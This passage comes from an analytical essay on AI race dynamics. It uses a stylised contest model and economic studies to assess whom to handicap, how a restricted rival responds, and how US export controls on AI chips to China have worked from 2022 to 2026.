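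They would probably also agree on whom to restrict. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in contests with three or more players, the most able player is usually the main target because that player is the greatest threat to everyone else. In experiments where three people compete over several rounds, players who lead before the final round likewise suffer the most sabotage. Players who expect this hold back early to avoid taking the lead. For the United States, a bigger field would reduce the gain from handicapping China and make America more likely to be a target itself.

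Researchers disagree about whether sabotage makes a contest calmer. Chowdhury and Gürtler think it can help where effort is wasteful, because people who expect sabotage try less hard. Konrad finds that it may increase spending on lobbying. Both can happen in the running example, since handicapping the underdog reduces effort and moderately handicapping the favourite increases it.

### Whom to favour when safety competes with performance

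Total effort is only a rough measure of danger, because a state could spend heavily but mostly on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model that choice. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which raises its chance of winning through the same raffle formula, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. An outsider who wants safety controls the price of compute and can charge each developer a different price.

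The answers turn mainly on one quantity, which might be called the safety penalty. It measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. If the penalty is 1, a system with 1 per cent more performance has 1 per cent less safety for the same spending on safety. (Jensen and colleagues write this quantity as θ, which here remains the handicap weight.)

The analysis begins with identical developers who all pay the same price for compute. Raising that price makes a disaster less likely only when the penalty exceeds a threshold, which is the rate at which safety improves with compute divided by the rate at which performance does. If both grow with the square root of compute, the threshold is 1. Above the threshold, a developer that doubles its compute for both safety and performance ends up less safe, so a higher price helps by making it buy less. Below the threshold,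 a higher price reduces safety more than it reduces the danger from performance.

A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the designer wishes, because the others can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely. When the penalty is fairly high, safety first falls as the favoured developer's compute gets cheaper, and recovers only when its advantage becomes overwhelming.

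They also ask whether a designer should back the developer that is better at producing performance, as the United States is. In their illustration, one developer is twice as productive as the other, and the subsidy halves the price of compute. When the penalty is low, it is better to back the weaker developer, because backing the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut corners. When the penalty is moderately high, backing the stronger developer is best, because it takes some pressure off the one most likely to win. When the penalty is very high, giving no subsidy is best, though backing the stronger developer is still better than backing the weaker one.

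Amodei's case for a margin holds in the middle of this range but not across all of it, and a modest lead may be worse than none. Showing that the favoured side cares more about safety isn't enough to justify helping it either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, a designer should help the developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve, provided its rival thinks safety is nearly trivial. When their views differ less, either developer can be the better one to help. And if caring about safety means fearing the harm from a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the less fearful developer, because it would sacrifice more safety to catch up if it fell behind than the cautious one would.

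Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer at a finite number of test points and kept the patterns that held at all of them, so these results are not proven. They also study subsidies. A handicap on B shifts the odds in the same direction as a subsidy to A, but it should do less good because it gives A no extra compute to spend on safety. Nobody has a firm estimate of the penalty. Jensen and colleagues point to early signs that some measures of safety improve with scale much as performance does, but note that researchers have studied safety far less.

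Their model, like the running example, assumes that a developer wants performance only in order to win. In the example, A's effort approaches zero as θ does, because A has nobody left to beat. A government that expects AI to bring economic growth or medical advances would keep building even then. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience, the harm to others that a developer ignores when choosing its speed, and the contest itself. A handicap changes only the contest. A remains as impatient as before and as inclined to ignore the risk it imposes on others, so the fall in effort in the example is best read as an upper limit.

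### When a leader would rather share

In the running example, A always gains from a weaker B because the prize is fixed. If the rival's progress also makes the prize bigger, a leader may prefer a stronger rival. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers*, study a technology leader that can offer its technology to a laggard, which may accept or refuse. The technology has both civilian and military uses. Each country then divides its capacity between weapons and consumer goods. If peace holds, each keeps its own goods. If peace breaks down, the countries contest everything both have produced and divide it in proportion to their weapons.

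In the extreme case, conflict is certain and the leader's capacity is set at 100. If the laggard's capacity is above a third of that, both countries build the same number of weapons and the leader ends up with a quarter of their combined capacity, so it gains when the laggard improves. Below a third, the laggard puts everything into weapons, and each improvement in its capacity leaves the leader worse off. The leader's payoff falls from nearly 100 when the laggard has almost nothing to 33 when the laggard has a third of the leader's capacity, then rises to 50 when the two are equal.

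Handing over all its technology would thus bring the leader 50, and by these formulas it does better to withhold if the laggard starts below 12.5, an eighth of the leader's level. If the laggard can absorb only 60 per cent of the technology, it is worth less as a partner and the cut-off rises to 22.5. If it can absorb no more than a third, the leader never shares. Camacho and colleagues call this a low-technology trap, because leaders refuse to help the countries furthest behind. The trap shrinks as peace becomes more likely. If the technology has no military use and only raises civilian output, the leader is always willing to share, but the laggard may refuse.

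To test this, they measure technology transfer by counting patents that inventors in one country filed in another between 1995 and 2018, and they use sanctions as a sign of potential conflict. Among pairs of countries with sanctions, inventors in the leading country file fewer patents in laggards that are further behind and more in laggards with more patents of their own. In their main estimates, a gap ten times as large is associated with roughly a fifth fewer patents. The result on the size of the gap holds under several other definitions of leader and laggard. The result on laggards' own patents loses statistical significance when they compare only the top and bottom quarters of countries.

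The findings apply less well to the United States and China than to rich and poor countries. China is one of the ten leading inventors in the data, so the two would not count as leader and laggard. A rival six to nine months behind is also much closer than one with an eighth of the leader's technology, and at that distance the basic model implies that the United States would share its chips. One possible explanation for why it restricts them is that extra capacity adds little to civilian output. Camacho and colleagues find that if it adds little enough, the leader loses from every improvement in the laggard, however close the laggard already is. Another is that two countries may not be able to divide a decisive lead in AI, in which case the fixed prize of the running example describes the race better and A wants θ as low as it can manage.

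## Predicting how the handicapped state replies

A contestant can respond to a rule that its rival imposes, unlike one set by a neutral designer. In the running example, A's gains from halving the weight on B's effort depend on B accepting the new weight and spending whatever is best under it. But B can also build a substitute for what A is withholding, or restrict A in return. It may conclude from A's hostility that winning matters more than it had thought.

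### Building substitutes

Suppose B develops its own version of the restricted input and recovers half of the weight it lost, so that θ rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A wins 73 per cent of the time instead of 80, and its winnings fall from 64 to 52.9. Total effort rises from 24 to 29.8. If the substitute is as good as the original, the odds and the efforts return to where they were under equal treatment.

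B nets 2 at θ = 0.5 and 5.6 at θ = 1, so a perfect substitute is worth up to 3.6 to B. Before the handicap it was worth nothing, since B could buy the original. If B pays 3.6 for it, the two sides spend a total of 36.9, more than they would have if A had left B alone. A can't undo this by lifting the rule, because B keeps its factories.

A 2007 American rule allows a fairly clean test of whether firms behave like this. It required a licence to export certain goods to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. Exporters struggled to tell which Chinese firms had military ties, and many avoided the trade altogether. The draft rule had covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported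 any of the 59 restricted categories before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, and follows both groups to 2013.

Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent. Their imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The firms raised their R&D spending by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Applications related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1 per cent and those on other subjects by 41.6 per cent, so much of the new work had little to do with the restricted goods.

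Chinese firms that supplied these importers with the same kinds of goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies. The growth is so large partly because the firms had filed very few before. The increase was 0.07 applications per firm per year, which implies a starting rate of about 0.02, or one application per firm every fifty years. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax records, so the group may include firms that entered the business because of the rule.

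The running example doesn't predict any of this. With a fixed prize, the handicap makes B spend less (8 instead of 11.1), whereas these firms spent more. One likely reason is that the example has only one kind of spending, while a firm that loses an input has to pay to replace it as well as pay for its ordinary work.

The result shows only that Chinese firms responded to a restriction by trying harder, so it is not a forecast for advanced chips. A firm can file 41 per cent more patent applications and still make a worse product than the one it used to import. Liu and colleagues compare Chinese firms only with one another, so their results can't show whether any technological gap with American firms narrowed. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the comparison group. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm to a closely similar one, the rise in patents was still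 statistically significant, but the rise in R&D spending was not. They leave open whether the effect lasted or made the firms more productive. The rule covered some semiconductors but targeted military buyers, while the chip controls since 2022 also reach commercial AI laboratories.

Research on the Entity List, a different American policy, finds worse effects on the restricted firms. The list names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched 182 listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones and found that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing cuts a firm's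 revenue by 58 per cent and its employment by 33 per cent, though it doesn't usually put the firm out of business.

Several other studies do find that listed firms innovate more, but some of them measure R&D as a share of assets. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) suggests that this share may have risen only because assets shrank. In its data for 2015 to 2022, R&D spending itself did not change significantly. The firms under the strictest restrictions received more government support, so the state may pay for part of the reply even where firms don't.

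The studies probably disagree partly because the policies restrict different things. The 2007 rule cut off products, while listing a firm can also end its work with American researchers. The studies agree more about suppliers. Cao and colleagues find that Chinese firms in upstream fields, whose technologies the sanctioned fields use, patented modestly more. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, likewise find that sanctions hurt the targeted firms and their customers but make upstream firms more productive and original. Substitutes would come from these upstream firms, so a government that watches only the firms it has restricted will underestimate the reply.

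### When the input is hard to replace

In another well-studied case, China restricted exports of rare earths, 17 metals that manufacturers use in magnets, batteries and catalysts. In 2009 China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 per cent. Prices rose between tenfold and 45-fold. China removed the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

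Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, measured each manufacturing industry's exposure by how much it needs rare earths and how hard each metal is to replace. They compared more and less exposed industries before and after 2010. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed had 7.4 per cent more patents on saving rare earths or doing without them, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Inside China, they found no clear effect on either.

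These comparisons are between industries, so they can't show that the affected countries gained overall. In Alfaro and colleagues' simulations, those countries still lose, but new technology offsets almost all of the loss.

Manufacturers responded largely by learning to use smaller amounts of rare earths. New mines were slow to open. The main American mine reopened in 2015, soon closed because its owner went bankrupt, and resumed work only in 2018. The surge in patents faded after China lifted its quotas. China still controls about 90 per cent of the world's processing, and in April 2025 it was able to restrict rare earth exports again. Using less reduced the harm from the restrictions but did not end the dependence on China. Chinese AI developers who learn to get more from each chip may likewise remain dependent on foreign chips.

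A control on an input that is hard to replace can therefore slow a rival even while the rival's R&D rises. In Alfaro and colleagues' model, China gains from its export tax in the short run, before firms can change their technology, and other countries lose considerably. Firms then redirect their research towards saving the scarce input. The harder the input is to replace, the more painful the control is at first and the stronger this later response.

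Which phase matters depends on how long the race lasts. Compute is also harder to do without than rare earths. Car makers can design motors that use no rare earths, but training a frontier model always takes a lot of compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the combined computing power of the chips made by Huawei, China's leading producer, at about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even on very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's output. Huawei could therefore fall further behind even if it made more chips every year. Epoch AI also estimates less than 4 per cent for 2026 and identifies the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds an AI processor, as the main obstacle.

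A handicapped state can progress more slowly while pushing harder for substitutes. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang is back* that in November 2026 Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays under new American rules while China pressed for self-reliance. If home-made chips need another decade, as Dan Wang expects, and the race ends in five years, substitutes will arrive too late to restore much of B's weight. That is the best argument for a handicap, and the 2007 evidence doesn't refute it. But it depends on B having nowhere else to buy, and Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) found in *Throwing sand in the chips* that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose after the United States acted alone.

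Developing a substitute can also put pressure on the supplier before the substitute works. *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology* (Hall and Wylie, 2010) describes how the United States refused Australia the electronic systems that protect fighter aircraft from attack. Australia spent many years developing its own, with some success. The United States eventually granted access, and Australia abandoned its programme for fast jets in 2009. Hall and Wylie say it is debated whether Australia's work changed the US position, and they warn governments that such projects are expensive and uncertain. Australia is also an ally, so the United States had less to lose by granting access than it would with China.

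### Restricting in return

If B responds by halving the weight on A's effort, the two handicaps cancel and total effort returns to 33.3, but both states now bear the cost of a restriction. The table shows each state's winnings before subtracting that cost.

| | B leaves A alone | B halves the weight on A's effort |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves B alone | A 44.4, B 5.6 | A 25, B 12.5 |
| A halves the weight on B's effort | A 64, B 2 | A 44.4, B 5.6 |

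A gains at least 19.4 by restricting, whatever B does, and B gains at least 3.6, whatever A does. If each state's restriction costs it less than its minimum gain, both will impose one, and both will end up with their original odds after paying for the restrictions. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had held back.

The table also shows that a handicap weakens a state's incentive to retaliate. B would gain 6.9 by restricting A first, but only 3.6 by retaliating, because its chance of winning is by then so small that improving it brings in less. If B must give up 5 to impose a restriction, it would do so unprovoked but not in retaliation. That gives A a reason to move early. But A would lose 19.6 from B's retaliation, several times what B gains, so B may retaliate at a loss to get A's restriction lifted.

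Few states can halve what a rival's money buys. If B can reduce the weight on A's effort by only a fifth, A still wins 76 per cent of the time and nets 58, well above the 44.4 it would get with no restrictions on either side. China's best-known means of retaliation is restricting rare earth exports, as it did in April 2025 in response to American tariffs. The evidence from 2010 applies to these restrictions too, since they give the United States and its allies the same incentive to find substitutes.

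A trade model gives the same result as the table through different reasoning. In *Who Starts the Trade War?*, Wang and Zhou (2020) imagine a North that alone can make a strategic good, such as semiconductor chips, and a South that needs it for efficient manufacturing. The North bans exports of the good to keep manufacturing at home. The South then lets Northern firms into its market only if they hand over technology. The firms agree because access to the market is worth more to them than keeping the technology secret, even though handing it over is against the North's national interest.

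Under certain conditions on trade costs and technology, this pair of policies is the only equilibrium, so neither country can gain by changing its policy alone. Both countries are worse off than with free trade. The South has to use an inferior technology, and the North has to serve the Southern market through factories abroad, which costs more than exporting. If the North retaliates further by refusing the South's manufactured goods, the South still keeps its policy unless the North's technological advantage is large. A South with a bigger population is less likely to give in, because its home market can support its manufacturers. The model leaves out military rivalry, and the North might accept some economic loss for security.

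### Valuing victory more

Neither of those replies changes how much B wants to win, but a restriction might. If B takes the restriction as evidence that A would use a decisive lead against it, B has more reason to avoid losing. Similarly, in Stafford and colleagues' model of enmity, a laggard that fears its rival's victory takes greater risks.

Suppose the handicap (θ = 0.5) raises B's prize value from 50 to 80. B's effort is then 16.3, about twice the 8 it would be if its prize value stayed at 50, and A raises its own effort from 16 to 20.4 to protect its lead. Total effort is 36.7, more than the 33.3 without a handicap. A rise of roughly 43 per cent in B's prize value, to about 72, cancels the handicap's reduction in racing. If the hostility is mutual and both prize values rise, 39 per cent is enough.

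When B values the prize at 80, A still nets 51, compared with 44.4 under equal treatment, and the gain disappears only when B's value reaches 100. Between 72 and 100, the handicap makes the race more intense but still benefits A, so a government that judged the policy by its own prospects would count it as a success.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that American policy could provoke China into a race it has not yet joined, to be first to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. They say China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States. They also don't see the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They think American officials and companies have done the most to spread the idea of a race, and that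 some of them have a commercial interest in it. If the idea takes hold, China may feel compelled to act on it.

They see three dangers in this. The United States could lose the race, the race could lead to war, or both countries could cut corners on safety until nobody controls the resulting systems. They take Washington's repeated loosening of its chip controls, including its decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200, as a sign that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing. By the same reasoning, Beijing would see tight controls as racing.

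The argument depends on how far China's prize value could still rise. If China now wants AI mainly for economic growth, coming to believe that its survival is at stake could easily push the value past the break-even point. If its leaders already think the winner will dominate the other side, they would learn little from a chip restriction. Public statements are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe, because a government that was racing would have reasons to hide it. China is also only six to nine months behind the frontier, which takes a large effort, whether or not its goal is superintelligence.

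The historical cases offer little support for this third reply. Rare-earth patenting declined when China lifted its quotas, which suggests that manufacturers were reacting to scarcity rather than to a lasting sense of threat. In the 2007 case, private firms that needed to replace lost inputs made most of the extra effort. But these were companies, whereas the third reply is about governments coming to see AI as a matter of survival.

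Spending figures could help in principle. If B's prize value stays fixed, this handicap should cut its spending by more than a quarter, and B would spend more than before only if its prize value rose above about 62. In practice, the figures are hard to interpret because AI has come to look more valuable everywhere for reasons unrelated to chip controls, and spending on substitutes can look like spending driven by fear.

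A leading state can restrict chips and still try to limit the hostility this causes. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing research on AI safety, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of a powerful system. They point out that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### When the replies combine

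In the running example, B's side affects A's chance of winning only through the effective weight on B's effort multiplied by B's prize value. Under equal treatment, this product is 1 × 50 = 50. A handicap leaves A better off, before costs, only if the product is below 50 after B replies.

| Situation | Weight × B's prize value | A's chance of winning | Total effort | A's net winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
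| No handicap | 50 | 67% | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Handicap, no reply | 25 | 80% | 24 | 64 |
| Substitutes recover half of the lost weight | 37.5 | 73% | 29.8 | 52.9 |
| B's prize value rises to 80 | 40 | 71% | 36.7 | 51 |
| Both of these | 60 | 63% | 42.2 | 39.1 |
| Both, and B cuts the weight on A's effort by a fifth | 75 | 57% | 44.1 | 32.7 |

Either of the first two replies alone leaves A ahead of where it started, but both together leave it behind because their effects multiply. Each reply makes the others more attractive. A perfect substitute is worth 3.6 to B when B values victory at 50, and 9.3 when B values it at 80. A state that feels threatened will therefore pay for factories it would otherwise have thought too expensive.

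The replies also arrive at different speeds. B can decide within weeks that the stakes are higher, while substitutes may take a decade. In the example, A would net 51 in the years before the substitutes are ready and 39.1 afterwards, so early results would overstate the handicap's long-term benefit to A.

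## Testing a single government: US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, which gives four years of evidence on how a state behaves when it both competes in the AI race and sets rules for it. Washington has changed the rules repeatedly, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them in exchange for something. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, publishes the terms of each change.

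### From the first controls to the truce of 2025

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Whether a chip was covered depended partly on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded with two versions for China, the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise nearly as good. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted these chips too by replacing the data-exchange test with one based on processing power. It also extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, so that a Chinese firm couldn't take delivery at a foreign subsidiary.

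In 2025 the Trump administration began to bargain with the controls. In April it started requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China to comply with the 2023 limits. By August it had agreed to allow sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. Without it, a listed firm can buy through a subsidiary. Within two weeks, China widened its own controls on rare earths. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and on 10 November BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the Affiliates Rule on hold after about six weeks in force.

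The one-year suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. China also extended its suspension of an April 2025 ban on exporting dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the extension lasts two months from 10 November, and that China's commerce ministry linked it to what the two governments had agreed in trade talks. Each side now has a restriction on the other that it has written but is not enforcing, and the two suspensions end at almost the same time.

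### Selling the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China and that 25 per cent of the proceeds would go to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which stayed off limits.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then officials had worked from a presumption of denial, refusing a licence unless the applicant could overcome it. Now they decide case by case on exports from the United States to China or Macau if the chip has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance below 21,000. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations,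 and the H200 scores about 15,800. BIS expected roughly 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect a refusal.

Officials will consider an application in this way only if the exporter certifies that it meets several conditions. The sale must not delay American customers' orders or use up factory capacity that would have served them. A laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

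The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow up to one million chips. The 50 per cent cap is an unusual limit because it rises with American purchases, letting China buy one more H200 for every two that American companies buy. In the running example, B spends half as much as A even under equal treatment, so the cap wouldn't bind if both sides could buy only H200s. It holds China back because American companies can also buy Blackwell chips.

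BIS does not list the 25 per cent payment among the conditions in its summary of the rule. Trump called the payment a tariff, and Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the United States raised tariffs at the same time on chips with the same performance limits. The licensing rule helps make such a tariff collectable because it relaxes the policy only for exports from the United States and requires testing there. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore enter the country before going to China.

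The running example can show whether a sale of this kind makes sense for A. If the seller passes on the whole charge, a chip that cost 100 now costs 133, so B's money buys three quarters as much and θ is 0.75. B then spends 9.9, a quarter of which goes to A's government.

| Policy | Weight θ on B's effort | A's net winnings | Payment to A | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sale | 1 | 44.4 | 0 | 44.4 |
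| Sale with a 25 per cent charge | 0.75 | 52.9 | 2.5 | 55.4 |
| Refusal that halves B's weight | 0.5 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Refusal, but B recovers half of the lost weight | 0.75 | 52.9 | 0 | 52.9 |

A refusal that works is better for A than a taxed sale. Even if A counted everything B spent as American income and ignored the cost of making the chips, the sale would bring it only 62.8. But if enough chips reach B despite the refusal, A does worse than with a taxed sale, because B gets the computing power and A gets no money for it. The break-even point is an effective weight of about 0.69. Whether the January rule was a mistake therefore depends largely on how many restricted chips China was getting anyway. The actual policy is milder than the table suggests, because the H200 is not the best chip on sale and the newer ones are still subject to refusal.

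### Renting instead of buying

For the first four years of the controls, a Chinese company could lawfully rent time on chips that it was not allowed to buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. An independent data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and sell time on them to a company in Beijing.

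BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, narrows that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based, or with a parent, in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's client note, gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance. About 760 H200s provide that much. Frontier training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers customers far too small to train a leading model.

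Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several sites. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face export restrictions. Those that take on such customers later will need a licence when they do. The rule isn't a ban, because officials will decide on applications case by case. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

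BIS also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will divert the chips. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department can add more countries, and it warns that governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the licensing system.

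The rule came out a week after both governments extended their truce. China can respond by letting its suspension of the ban on dual-use exports to the 16 American organisations lapse in January, five weeks before the data centres' deadline. Its rare earth controls, which hurt manufacturers far more widely after 2010, are the greater threat. Both governments therefore have measures they could trade away by mid-January, and the remote-access rule may become one of them.

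### Scoring the government on the five conditions

| Condition | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Partly met | Everyone knows whom Washington prefers, but its reasons for the rules conflict |
| Instrument | Partly met | China can't yet replace the chips, but it still obtains many of them |
| Information | Not met | The low and high estimates of smuggled computing power differ more than fivefold |
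| Commitment | Not met | Washington has suspended, sold or withdrawn several rules within months |
| Coverage | Not met | China restricts American firms in return, and its own firms can buy through other countries |

The US government openly wants the United States to win, so it is not neutral, but a partisan designer could still run a contest. The problem is that it wants several other things from the same rules. The November rule cites security threats such as weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. The January rule was meant to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI, and it came with a charge that raises money only if China buys chips. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it also promised to promote the worldwide adoption of American technology.

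These aims call for different weights on B's effort. A government that wants revenue needs B to buy a lot, and one that wants the largest possible lead would sell B nothing. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the November rule as protecting America's lead in the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). He also declared that America's "most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" to its foremost enemy. That is true of Blackwell chips, but ten months earlier the same government had opened the way to H200 sales. A Chinese planner can't tell from this record whether the next change will depend on military risk, the size of the American lead or the price on offer.

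The chip controls still constrain China because its factories can't yet make enough substitutes, though the main shortage has shifted from processors to memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, would have enough capacity for Huawei's AI processors by the end of 2025, with advanced production reaching 45,000 silicon wafers a month by then and 80,000 in 2027. But each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could remain around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. As Chinese memory production grows, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips becomes the main limit, and Epoch AI expects them to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until 2030.

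Smuggling has weakened the controls much more than substitutes have. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, or roughly what the American laboratory xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, more than half of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. China would then have less than 1.6 million H100s' worth from all other sources, so even the median would be at least 29 per cent of its total.

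SemiAnalysis has a higher figure. Its December 2026 report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That would power about a million H100s, since each draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling. The estimate comes a year later than Epoch AI's and falls inside its range, so the two are compatible.

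Chinese companies have also remotely accessed chips that never entered China. Erich Grunewald, who writes about chip smuggling, concludes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If he is right, closing both routes completely and permanently would roughly halve that computing power.

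The running example gives a rough idea of what sealing the leaks would be worth. Suppose the two sides' chances depended on computing power alone. With the sevenfold American advantage that Dan Wang estimates, A would win 88 per cent of the time and net 77. If China lost half of its computing power, the ratio would be 14 to 1, and A would win 93 per cent of the time and net 87. Sealing the leaks would therefore help A much less than its existing lead does. These numbers overstate the effect of the controls, because American companies would probably have more computing power than Chinese ones without them, and because software and talent matter too.

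The US government knows little about where the chips go, and outsiders have found much of the evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The records could differ for other reasons, so the gap suggests smuggling but does not prove it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced routes still active in September 2026, including purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia.

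Researchers have also found fingerprints of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). If that method proves reliable, a government could examine a published model to learn which chips had produced it, but only after the model had been made. A company could avoid the test by keeping its models private.

The rules depend heavily on what sellers report. Under the January rule, exporters supply the shipment figures used to apply the 50 per cent cap, though BIS has promised to check their certifications. The November rule applies when the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, so it may not cover a sale to a well-disguised customer. But BIS now requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, which should make it harder for them to claim ignorance.

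The government does worst on commitment. Besides the changes already described, it withdrew the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule before enforcing it. Congress made such changes easy by exempting export controls from the usual requirements for public notice, comment and delay, so BIS can put a new rule into effect the day it publishes it. That speed helps against smugglers, but it gives a rival little reason to treat any particular rule as permanent.

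Responsibility for the rules isn't stable either. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. If departments want different things from the controls, the terms may depend on which department is writing them at the time.

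In theory, a contestant that sets the rules is tempted to tighten the handicap once its rival has spent. The November rule fits this prediction, since data centres had bought chips and signed up Chinese customers under a policy that dated from 2009. But most of the reversals since 2025 loosened the controls, because Washington got a truce or a share of the revenue in return. Loosening can harm A's position just as much. Suppose B expects a handicap of 0.5 to apply only half the time. A then gains 9.8 from it on average instead of 19.6. A perfect substitute, worth up to 3.6 to B under a permanent handicap, is still worth up to 1.8 and keeps working in the years when the handicap is off, so B still has a reason to build factories.

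Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the controls as expanding since 2022 "in fits and starts", with an unmistakable long-term trend. If they are right, Chinese companies should plan for less access despite individual reversals. That would make the controls more credible, but it would also strengthen the case for investing in substitutes now. Congress could write the controls into a statute, which later presidents would find harder to trade away, and Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation.

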